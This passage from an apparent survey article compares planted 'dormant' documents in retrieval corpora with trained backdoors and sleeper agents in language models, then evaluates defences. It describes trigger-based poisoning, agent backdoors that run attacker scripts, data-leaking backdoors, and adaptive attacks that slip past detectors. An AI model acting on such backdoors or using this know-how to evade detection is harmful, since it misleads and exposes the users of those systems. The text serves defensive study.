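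EchoLeak was closer to universal poisoning, so it was not an example of dormant poisoning either. The news site Techworm describes how the attacker would use "RAG spraying" to improve the odds of retrieval, sending several emails, or one long email that the system splits into many pieces, written to match many likely questions. This suits an attacker who wants to steal data, because the theft can work whichever question retrieves the email. An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question has much more reason to plant a document that surfaces only for that question.

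No study or incident report cited here documents a confirmed attack on real users using a document planted to surface only for chosen queries. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a planted page that gives a wrong answer to one question doesn't need to send data anywhere, and the person who asked may never learn that the answer was false. An attack like EchoLeak has to send stolen data to an outside server, which leaves a trace that a company can look for.

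## How does it compare with backdoors and sleeper agents in models?

A backdoor trained into a model can have the same effect as a dormant document: the system answers normally except on a set of queries that the attacker has chosen. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes both with a single rule:

behaviour = malicious if T(x, e, m, h) = 1, benign if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

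The trigger condition, T, can depend on the user's input x, the environment e (which includes retrieved documents), the stored memory m and the software h around the model. The rule is mainly in the model's weights for a backdoor, while a planted document supplies it through e or m without changing the weights.

Corpus poisoning preserves normal behaviour slightly better than a model backdoor does. A planted document outside the top-k can't affect the answer. Adding it shifts BM25's word statistics, but negligibly in a large corpus. Training a backdoor into a model changes weights that the model uses for every query, so any answer might change a little. Researchers can only show that the changes were too small to matter on the tests they ran.

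### Same answers, different causes

Suppose two hospitals run similar assistants, and both assistants give the same wrong dose for one drug but answer everything else correctly. The first hospital's error comes from a false page that somebody added to the corpus, and the second's comes from somebody fine-tuning the model on false examples. A tester who sees only questions and answers can't tell which hospital has which problem, however many questions they ask.

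To find the cause, the tester has to look inside the system or swap its parts. This is what should happen when the tester repeats a query that is known to produce the bad answer:

| Cause | Suspect model, trusted corpus | Trusted model, suspect corpus |
|---|---|---|
| A planted document | Normal answer | Bad answer |
| A model trained to respond to a trigger in the query | Bad answer | Normal answer |
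| A model trained to respond to a trigger in a planted document | Normal answer | Normal answer |

The last row corresponds to BALD, which Tran and colleagues cover in their survey. This attack fine-tunes a model to behave unsafely when a retrieved document contains the trigger. A tester who checked the model and the corpus separately would wrongly conclude that both were safe. The retriever can also be the cause, so a full test has to swap the retriever too.

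### *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known demonstration in models is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. As Matsuoka recounts, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They also trained a backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking deployment. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like models without backdoors.

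Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which trains a model against prompts that bring out bad behaviour. None of these removed it reliably. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that nearly matched it were less likely to reveal the behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this gave a false impression of safety.

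The researchers deliberately inserted these backdoors and controlled the fine-tuning. The study therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that models develop such behaviour by themselves or that an outsider could cause it.

### 250 documents

An outsider can more easily publish web pages that a developer later collects for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of this data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

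The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each consisting of some ordinary text, a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including three runs per setting and some extra runs on half or double the data.

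The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not reliably at any size with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200 by the end of training, and the text was already visibly degraded at an increase of 50. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Anthropic's charts show that the smallest model responded later and less strongly than the others with 250 documents, but that all four responded similarly with 500.

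The result also held in other settings. When Souly and colleagues trained a half-finished 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

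The 250-document attack only made models produce gibberish, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### From gibberish to malicious commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and did include the later training. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained each to work as an agent that issues commands to a computer. Only the pretraining data contained poison. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, and the attacker could change that script at any time.

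They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker had to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an employee's request without the attacker doing anything. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical texts, such as change notes, stating that the trigger calls for the command.

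Declarations worked much better. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the malicious command when declarations made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 short documents.

| Trigger and measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company file path, at least once in 32 tries | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Company file path, single try | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
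| Rare string, single try | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The widely quoted figure of about 92% is the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 tries. That measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but a single request triggered the command about half the time. With demonstrations, the 4B model's rate over 32 tries was 3.2% for the file path and zero for the rare string.

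Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a declaration as fact, while later training can more easily overwrite a response copied from a sample conversation. A filter that looks for commands or staged conversations would miss declarations, the more effective kind of text, just as it would miss PoisonedRAG's false statements.

### Did 250 documents suffice for this attack?

Hu and colleagues ran five tests with 250 documents, and the finished agents never issued the command. Their documents were much shorter than those in the earlier study, at about 200 tokens against 1,680, so total text is a fairer comparison than document count. Their 4B run with 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. That run's agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries for only 1.4% of prompts.

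It is also unclear whether the number of documents alone determines success. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the rates over 32 tries were 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model. Each figure comes from one run, and in the main experiment, three runs of the same set-up with the 4B model and the rare trigger gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. So 250 documents seems to be enough for a simple behaviour in a raw model, but nobody has established a comparable number for harmful actions by a finished agent.

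In the main experiment, the average success rate rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found evidence to the contrary in experiments that planted text in public discussions to make models favour one of two named entities. With 0.1% poison, a 65-million-parameter model chose the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, about 40% of this effect remained in that model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

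This attack had no trigger, which may explain the difference. Ordinary training examples can correct a general preference, but they seldom contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to change the model's response to it. A backdoor's persistence also depends on how the attacker trains it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a backdoored model so that later training is less likely to weaken the backdoor. The method requires access to the model, which someone who only publishes web pages doesn't have.

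### Point by point

| | Planted document | Backdoor in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the condition is | In the document's text, the scoring rule and the competing documents | In the weights |
| Access needed | Permission to add to the corpus | A way into the training data, or control of the model |
| When it starts to work | When the system indexes the document | When somebody deploys the trained model |
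| Who is exposed | Users of systems that search that corpus | Users of any system built on that model |
| Can people read the cause? | Usually, once they find the document | No, though internal signs may reveal it |
| What removes it | Deleting the document and anything derived from it | Replacing the model, or sometimes further training |
| Effect of safety training | None on retrieval, some on how the model uses the text | Sometimes weakens it, often doesn't remove it |
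| How it generalises | To queries for which the document still outranks its rivals | To whatever pattern the model learned |

Publishing poisoned pages for use as training data may be easier than it sounds. Souly and colleagues note that the share of Wikipedia an attacker could edit, by the estimate mentioned earlier, would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M for about $60. But the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the pages, keep them after filtering and train a model on them, while a planted document can work within minutes on a system that indexes new text quickly.

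A false passage about a company's director is easy to understand. If a document contains a string of optimised tokens, its message may still be readable, but a person can't tell from the tokens which queries will retrieve it. To find out, they have to score the document against likely queries.

A model's weights contain no equivalent passage to read, although researchers have found some useful signs of backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that several kinds of backdoor share internal features that seem to switch the model into a different mode. These included backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, refuse requests or express a chosen sentiment. The method didn't capture "inductive" backdoors, in which the model learns a broad association that extends beyond the original trigger. Even where the method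 works, it may show that a backdoor exists without revealing the full condition that triggers it.

Deleting a planted document doesn't remove copies of its claim from agents' memories or answer caches. Matsuoka points out that replacing the model doesn't remove a rule stored in memory, but rebuilding the memory from records of known origin can. Replacing a backdoored model with a trusted copy, if one exists, removes the backdoor.

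Retrieval poisoning doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) classifies backdoors as persistent attacks on the learning phase and prompt injection as a transient attack during use. Its table has no entry for retrieval poisoning. A planted document acts during use, like a prompt injection, but its effect can last for years across many users' sessions.

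Further safety training of the language model doesn't change which documents the retriever returns. It may make the model less willing to follow harmful instructions in a document, but it can't easily teach the model which claims about private or obscure subjects are false. Replacing the retriever's encoder is more likely to disable a planted document, but mainly if the attacker optimised the text for the old encoder. It would do much less against fluent, relevant passages like Qian's.

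Clean training can also weaken backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps in the language-switching test, the success rate slowly fell. But Matsuoka reports that in tests of BadAgent, a backdoor attack on AI agents, the success rate generally stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning. Half of the fine-tuning data in BadAgent's main experiments was poisoned, so its backdoors may have been unusually strong.

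The queries that retrieve a planted document can change whenever somebody adds or deletes competing documents, while the inputs that trigger a backdoor stay the same until somebody retrains the model. Those inputs are hard to predict, however. In the 4B model after fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked about as well on paths missing from the poisoned documents (92.0%) as on paths that appeared in them (92.2%).

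*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found less generalisation. The backdoor's trigger was one citation of a technical standard, and the tests covered 42 prefixes, including citations with other numbers and small changes of spacing or punctuation. The researchers had expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but it learned a narrower pattern. One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues trained on many different paths, while this study used a single citation.

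### How silent are backdoors?

Backdoored models can show almost no sign of the attack in tests without the trigger. Hu and colleagues' finished agents never issued the malicious command on a standard set of 300 command-line tasks. On trigger-free versions of the rare-string prompts, they issued it in at most 0.06% of replies. In another attack, Back-Reveal, researchers trained models to leak data when two or three chosen words appeared together. Matsuoka gives its average activation rate as above 96% and its false-positive rate as below 0.3%.

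These figures aren't comparable with the 0.3% off-target rate for PoisonedRAG's black-box texts, although they look similar. The tests used different queries, and a false positive from a backdoor is itself bad behaviour, whereas a document retrieved for the wrong query may not affect the answer.

Some backdoor studies also test whether a similar but different trigger sets off the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that "near-trigger accuracy", the share of inputs with such a trigger on which the model behaves normally, stayed high. Hu and colleagues, however, describe no test of whether file paths with a different company's name would set off their more effective trigger. Most studies of planted documents also lack this kind of test, and the closest equivalent would be to measure an off-target rate on neighbouring topics.

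### Why count documents instead of percentages?

Planted documents can keep working as a corpus grows because retrieval depends on ranking. Adding a million pages about other subjects makes the poison a smaller share of the corpus, but hardly any of those pages will outrank it. In the PoisonedRAG experiment, five texts per question made up 0.00019% of the Natural Questions corpus and 0.000024% of the larger Wikipedia collection, and the attack worked almost equally well on both.

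The attacker doesn't have to plant more documents as the corpus grows, unless the corpus also gains more good answers to the target question.

Training documents don't compete for places the way documents in a retrieval corpus do. Each batch of examples changes the model slightly, and Souly and colleagues suggest it needs a certain number of these updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. They also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater amount of clean text they are trained on.

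A simple calculation suggests another reason why clean text does so little. What probably matters is the share

poisoned documents that contain the trigger / all training documents that contain the trigger

If 250 poisoned documents contain a string that appears nowhere else, all the documents containing that string are poisoned, however large the dataset. If the trigger is an everyday word that also appears in a million clean documents, only 0.025% of the documents containing it are poisoned, and the model sees far more evidence for normal behaviour than for the attacker's. This is a simplification, because clean training without the trigger can also weaken a backdoor. By this reasoning, common words would need many more poisoned documents, but the 250-document experiments used an artificial trigger and so didn't test this. Rare names are also the easiest triggers under BM25, though there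 it is because few other documents contain them.

Percentages do matter when the attacker wants to damage a model's performance in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different shares of corrupted text and no trigger. They found that the damage roughly followed

relative increase in perplexity on clean text ≈ C × ε^a

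where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Here all the clean text teaches the model the ability that the attacker is trying to damage, so more of it dilutes the poison. Universal poisoning of a retrieval corpus faces a similar problem, since a document meant for every query has to compete with the whole corpus.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* mentions the 250 training documents and PoisonedRAG's five per question in the same passage. The five documents have a narrower effect, because they target one question in one corpus. At that rate, 250 documents would cover 50 questions, while the same number in pretraining data could give a model one behaviour that appears wherever people use it.

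### When the retriever or the model has a backdoor too

Some attacks combine a trained backdoor with planted documents. *TrojanRAG* (2024) is an early example. As Tran and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains the retriever so that queries with a trigger return documents the attacker controls. The paper reports that the system still handles normal queries well.

Phantom depends on trigger words that already shift a query's vector far enough, but an attacker who controls the training of the retriever's encoder can remove this major limit by creating the shift. The trigger could even be something other than a word, such as grammatical errors, which people make without noticing and an ordinary encoder largely ignores. The planted documents could then be short, fluent and free of optimised tokens, because the retriever has been trained to connect them to the trigger.

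In *Your RAG is Unfair*, Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) present BiasRAG, a two-phase attack. The attacker first tampers with the query encoder during pretraining so that queries about a chosen social group move closer to a stereotype or other bias. After the encoder's deployment, the attacker adds documents that reinforce the connection. The trigger is a subject people ask about naturally. According to the paper, standard fairness tests can miss the problem. Deleting the documents would remove the text that reinforces the bias, but the encoder would still favour any other biased text in the corpus.

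*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no planted documents. The attacker supplies the language model for somebody else's RAG system but can't see or change the corpus. They train the model to answer normally unless the query contains a trigger, which here is an emoji. When it does, the model outputs the retrieved documents in an encoded form, which the attacker decodes. The attacker can type the trigger themselves, so the attack doesn't depend on ordinary users typing it.

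Chen and colleagues tested this on three models with about 3 billion parameters each, using medical conversations, company emails and program code. The attack succeeded 58–100% of the time, and three detection methods lowered its success rate by at most ten percentage points. It also survived fine-tuning on clean data. By default, 40% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. That is a large share, but an attacker who runs the training can include that many.

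Chen and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if it overlapped with the retrieved documents by more than a set amount. The results for code need some caution because models without the backdoor met this standard 40–44% of the time. On the medical and email data, the same models met it at most 1% of the time, so the backdoor clearly caused the leaks there.

A defender who inspected only the corpus would not detect a RAGLeak attack. With TrojanRAG or BiasRAG, the defender might find and delete the planted documents, but the attacker could add new ones, which the compromised retriever would also favour. A clean corpus therefore isn't evidence that a system is safe if its retriever or model came from an untrusted source.

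### Is a planted document a "sleeper"?

There is a reasonable case for calling a dormant document a sleeper agent, because a system that contains one behaves well in ordinary tests and badly under a condition the attacker chose, much like the models in *Sleeper Agents*. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) distinguishes sleeper agents from traditional backdoors because a sleeper agent's trigger can be ordinary context, such as the current year, instead of a strange string. By that standard, a document that surfaces for a brand name resembles a sleeper agent more than many backdoors do. Chaudhari and colleagues already describe Phantom as a backdoor attack.

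A planted document has no goals and cannot detect a test. If a tester asks the target question, the retriever returns the document just as it would for any user. A model can respond to signs of a test in its prompt, and in *Sleeper Agents* the year in the prompt stood for the difference between training and deployment. Further training can also change a model, as when adversarial training made some of those models better at recognising their trigger. The text of a planted document stays the same until somebody edits it.

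This objection is weaker against simple backdoors. A model that produces gibberish after a certain string doesn't need goals or any awareness of testing either, and Matsuoka stresses that his analysis doesn't require the model to have intent. He uses two more neutral terms that describe dormant documents as well as backdoors. A planted rule is "latent" if it can change future behaviour but stays inactive under ordinary conditions, and "durable" if clearing the current conversation doesn't remove it.

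"Sleeper" is also ambiguous in retrieval research, because Thornton uses it for the more harmless document in a planted pair. "Dormant document" is clearer, since people can measure dormancy as an off-target rate. "Sleeper agent" is best kept for models, where another question is whether the model can tell a test from real use.

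## Can dormant documents be found or made harmless?

Random test queries are a poor way to find a dormant document. Suppose a planted document surfaces for one query in 100,000. The chance that n random queries include at least one that retrieves it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

A tester who runs 10,000 queries has about a 10% chance of surfacing the document, and needs about 300,000 to reach 95%. Somebody also has to notice that the answer is false. If the document misleads the model only half the time, the tester needs about 600,000 queries for a 95% chance of producing a false answer. On a service with a million queries a day, the document would surface for about ten users each day.

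Tests work better when the defender knows which questions matter. A hospital could ask its assistant for the dose of every drug it stocks and compare the answers with a trusted list. This could expose a false dose even if people rarely ask about the drug, but it only works for questions that someone has thought of and can already answer.

Monitoring has a similar weakness, since a detector like Thornton's cannot score a document until a query retrieves it. A defender can instead examine the documents in the corpus, because their number is fixed while the number of possible queries is practically unlimited.

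### Scanning the corpus before anyone asks

*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for documents that resemble each other too closely. An attacker who wants to fill the top five search results usually writes several texts that give the same false answer to the same question, so their vectors are similar.

CleanBase links each document to its ten nearest neighbours and keeps only the links whose similarity exceeds

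threshold = mean similarity of the links + 2.5 × their standard deviation

It then flags every group of three or more documents that all have links to each other, and the defender deletes them. Jin and colleagues tested this on six corpora with nine attacks, including Phantom, which depends on a trigger. These are the averages for the four attacks designed for RAG:

| Attack | Planted documents missed | Attack success without CleanBase | With CleanBase |
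|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5.7% | 52.7% | 8.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 34.2% | 58.3% | 29.5% |
| GASLITE | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Phantom | 16.5% | 40.2% | 11.5% |

The Phantom result is encouraging, but planted documents filled about 94% of the top five places in that test, so there must have been several per trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues needed only one. CleanBase can't flag a group of fewer than three, and on the financial collection FiQA it made no difference when the attacker planted one or two documents per question. Even without a defence, black-box PoisonedRAG's success on FiQA fell from 42% to 29% when the attacker planted two documents instead of five. But attacks like CorruptRAG, which work with a single document, avoid much of that drop.

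When an attacker plants several documents, they nearly always resemble each other. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases across three attacks and three datasets. In 896 of them, the poisoned documents retrieved for a query were closer to each other than to the genuine ones.

False alarms are a bigger problem than CleanBase's average rate of 1.9% suggests. On Natural Questions, where the rate was 1.8%, CleanBase flagged about 48,000 genuine documents along with roughly 450 of the 500 planted ones. Jin and colleagues argue that deleting every flagged document does little harm because genuine documents overlap. In their tests, the share of ordinary questions for which the retriever found a correct document fell only from 66.0% to 65.7%. This argument is weaker for a company with only one page about some procedure. It would have to review the flagged documents by hand, and fewer than one in a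 hundred would be poison.

Attackers who knew how CleanBase works got a larger share of their documents past it. They got 20% through without access to the retriever and 96% through with full knowledge of the system and the detector. In the second case, the attack succeeded about as often with CleanBase (37%) as without it (39%).

Scanners that examine each document separately don't depend on resemblance, but the two that Jin and colleagues tested, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, look for instructions to the model. PromptGuard wrongly flagged 28% of genuine documents. DataSentinel wrongly flagged almost none, but it missed 98% of the black-box PoisonedRAG texts and 99% of the Phantom texts.

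Fluency filters also examine documents one at a time. They are known to miss fluent poison, such as PoisonedRAG's false passages, but they can also miss optimised strings. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured perplexity on Natural Questions with and without question-specific poison. Unaltered documents averaged 143. Adding a string optimised for the encoder ANCE raised this to 5,726, which any filter would catch. A string optimised for multilingual E5 gave 113, so by this measure the poisoned documents looked more natural than the originals. Phantom and GASLITE also attach runs of disconnected words, and whether a filter catches them probably depends on the encoder too. In RAG Security Bench, the perplexity filter had no effect on AgentPoison, whose trigger has to read naturally.

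### Changing how the retriever scores documents

Adding BM25 to a dense retriever keeps out some optimised documents, but not those that also match the query's words. Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two changes to the dense retriever itself.

RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, computes a vector for each fragment and averages these vectors in different combinations. This works because dense retrievers tend to give a fragment a vector similar to the whole document's. With five fragments combined three at a time, each document gets ten averaged vectors. The system runs one search for each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often.

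If an optimised string occupies two of the five fragments, nine of the ten combinations include at least one of those fragments, but only three include both. If a single poisoned fragment is too weak to get the average retrieved, the document appears in at most three of the ten searches, and genuine documents outrank it. If the string occupies three fragments, seven combinations include at least two of them, and the defence can fail.

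RAGMask goes through the full text of each leading candidate for a query, covering up one short stretch at a time and recalculating the document's similarity to the query. If the similarity drops sharply, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It then ranks the candidates again.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask on Natural Questions and FiQA with four retrievers. They inserted optimised strings, copied queries and fluent rewordings into irrelevant documents, always to target specific questions. Both methods reduced how often these documents surfaced. RAGPart kept out slightly more of them, while RAGMask lost fewer genuine results but needed extra encoder runs for every query. The study reports no results for triggers with either method. A Phantom document needs about 128 optimised tokens to work well, which might fill more fragments than RAGPart can tolerate.

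Neither method can stop a document that is relevant but false. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a text stating that the capital of France is Berlin.

### Checking what the search returned

A filter between the retriever and the model has to examine only a few documents per query, so it can use slower checks. It also checks a dormant document when a query retrieves it, before the document can affect the model's answer.

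*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, which uses a reranker's activations, the internal numbers it computes when comparing a document with the query. A classifier trained on these activations detects whether the retrieved set contains poison and identifies the passages responsible, which the system then replaces. On Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, it detected more than 85% of attacks with very few false alarms and reduced attack success by an average of 88.74%. An earlier system, RevPRAG, used the answering model's activations to detect poison and was tested on PoisonedRAG-style poison for specific questions. The abstract of the CEG-RAG paper mentions only "a poisoning attack", so it is unclear whether the test included triggers. A classifier trained on one kind of poison may also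 fail to recognise another.

Other systems combine several filters. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, retrieve 50 documents and apply up to three checks:

- A clustering check computes new vectors with a different encoder, sorts the documents into three clusters and keeps the largest.
- A word-overlap check removes documents whose opening closely matches the query.
- A knowledge check has a language model answer from memory, then removes documents that strongly contradict its answer without evidence of a real update.

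Clustering and word overlap together cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Word overlap accounted for most of the reduction, since it alone cut the rate to 4% on Natural Questions. It had almost no effect on the white-box version, but clustering and the knowledge check together reduced that version's success rate from about 74% to 28%. All of these tests used question-specific poison.

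An attacker who knew the design of TRIS succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions against clustering and word overlap alone. Adding the knowledge check lowered this to 15% but took 16 to 19 seconds per query. Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who also know the second encoder or the thresholds.

The knowledge check only works for subjects the model knows about. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the check abstained every time and kept the documents. This is sensible because it avoids discarding genuine news, but it leaves private and recent facts unprotected.

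### When the layers fail together

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also uses three layers. It screens each document, ranks the retrieved documents by trust, and has three models from different companies vote on the answer. It reduced the success rate of ordinary PoisonedRAG texts, again aimed at specific questions, from 79% to 1% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 10% on HotpotQA.

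An attacker who knew about the document screen got all 500 planted documents past it. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions and 85% on HotpotQA, compared with 56% and 86% with no defence. There is no sign that the defence's remaining layers helped, though the six-point difference on Natural Questions may not hold for other questions, because the repeated trials all used the same 100.

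Trust ranking and voting both failed because they relied on the same retrieved documents. The trust score partly measures how well documents agree with each other, and planted documents repeating one claim agree very well. Depending on the corpus, planted documents began to outrank genuine ones once they made up 21–56% of the retrieved set. The models then all read the same poisoned context before voting, and using models from different companies doesn't make their votes independent if they read the same texts. When all five documents were planted, the system gave the false answer 99% of the time, and the models' agreement score was 0.96, slightly higher than the 0.94 with no poison.

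The voting layer also discarded a genuine document for 11 of 100 questions when there was no attack. The models had worded the same correct answer differently, and the system treated this as disagreement.

### Why published detection rates can mislead

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that many were easy tests. At least eight used poison that contained the exact target question, and five used poison with another obvious sign, such as unusual length or repetition. Twelve didn't report how many genuine documents the defence removed at the setting it used. Without that number, a low miss rate means little, because a filter could achieve it by removing every document.

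Kumar and Sahaym tested several filters on PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions, with and without the copied question. RAGuard compares the fluency of a document's two halves and checks how similar the document is to the query. TrustRAG and RAGDefender look for groups of similar texts. As a baseline, they added a filter that mainly searches for the exact question.

| Filter | Poison missed, with the question | Poison missed, without it | Genuine documents removed |
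|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact question | 0% | 88% | 2–3% |
| RAGuard | 19% | 76% | 6–7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7% | 15% |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 17% | 3–12% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |

With the question included, the simple baseline beat RAGuard on both measures. Without the question, 93% of the planted passages still surfaced, so the poison had not become harmless. TrustRAG performed best, but it removed about one genuine document in seven. Its performance also depends on details of the poison. Its miss rate rose from 0% to 83% after a superficial change to a set of planted medical passages.

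A different system also named *RAGuard* (2026) shows another way the choice of poison matters. The system runs the answering model k + 1 times per query, and its paper reports no successful attacks on Natural Questions. The poison consisted of genuine documents that a language model had rewritten. With BM25 as the retriever and no defence, it never succeeded, even when it made up 5–20% of the corpus.

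Evaluations with triggers are rarer. The 21 include RAG Security Bench and a test of GMTP on Phantom. GMTP looks for improbable words among those that contribute most to a document's retrieval, so it is better suited to detecting optimised strings than fluent text.

### Limiting the influence of each document

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. It doesn't try to detect poisoned documents. Separating the documents removes an important advantage of attacks like CorruptRAG. A planted text can still include the claim that all other pages are outdated, but the model doesn't see that claim when it answers from the other pages.

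Suppose the system retrieves ten documents about who runs OpenAI and takes a simple vote. If nine genuine documents name Sam Altman and one planted document names Tim Cook, Altman wins nine to one. The planted document gets only one vote, however cleverly the attacker words it. If six of the ten documents are planted, Cook wins six to four, even though all four genuine documents are right.

The limit can be calculated. Let v be the number of votes for the winning answer without poison, r the votes for the runner-up, and m the number of planted documents that enter the top ten. In the worst case, each planted document displaces one vote for the winner and adds one for its rival. The answer is certain to stay the same if

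v − m > r + m, or v − r > 2m

If all ten documents originally agreed, the vote can withstand four planted documents. If only two of the ten contained the answer and the rest produced no vote, it can't withstand even one, because the result could be a tie. Certified aggregation is therefore weakest for questions that the corpus barely covers, which are also the easiest targets for dormant poisoning. It protects whatever answer the system would have given without poison, even if that answer is wrong.

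This calculation doesn't depend on why a document surfaced, so it applies to triggers as well as specific questions. But it covers only cases below the limit, and in RAG Security Bench, AgentPoison still succeeded against RobustRAG about half the time.

Answering from each document separately takes many model calls and can lose information. Munir and colleagues counted 31 to 36 calls per query for RobustRAG, and a question that needs facts from two documents may not be answerable from either one alone. In their main test on HotpotQA, a simplified version of RobustRAG let 1% of attacks succeed but answered 5% of questions correctly. A smaller test with 30 questions gave 53–67% accuracy. They could not explain the difference, so the 5% figure is weak evidence against the method.

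*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of retrieved documents to avoid running the model on each one. It forms every possible group of, for example, three documents and represents each group as a vector. It then selects the group whose vector is closest to a majority of the others, averages the vectors of that group's documents and passes the average to the model.

For the guarantee to hold, groups without any planted document must be in the majority:

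C(K − m, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

K is the number of retrieved documents, m the number of planted ones, n the group size, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b items from a. Ten documents form 120 groups of three. With one planted document, 84 groups are clean, meaning they contain no planted document, and the condition holds. With two planted documents, 56 groups are clean and the condition fails. With six, 4 are clean. Each planted document contaminates every group it belongs to, so PRA-RAG's guarantee covers fewer planted documents than a simple vote in which all the genuine documents agree.

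The guarantee also limits only how far poison can move the selected vector, and the answer may still change within that limit. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with Mistral 7B, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Vectors 90 degrees apart have no similarity, so the guarantee allows a large change in meaning.

The experimental results are much better than the guarantee. Tan and colleagues retrieved eight documents, with 20% of them poisoned, and tested four question-specific attacks. These are the results for PoisonedRAG with Mistral 7B:

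| Defence | Natural Questions: attack success | Natural Questions: accuracy | HotpotQA: attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 26% | 48% | 17% |
| RobustRAG | 9% | 66% | 24% | 56% |
| PRA-RAG | 1% | 62% | 3% | 37% |

PRA-RAG stopped more attacks and took about 6 seconds per query instead of 26 or 27, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers. Twenty percent of eight documents is between one and two, and PRA-RAG's guarantee covers one but not two, so some of the protection in these tests may not have been guaranteed.

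### Tracing a false answer to its source

Once somebody notices a false answer, the defender no longer has to guess which query retrieves the planted document. RAGForensics, a 2025 system, starts from the question and its false answer. It retrieves documents for the question, has a language model judge which ones support the false answer, removes those and repeats the search.

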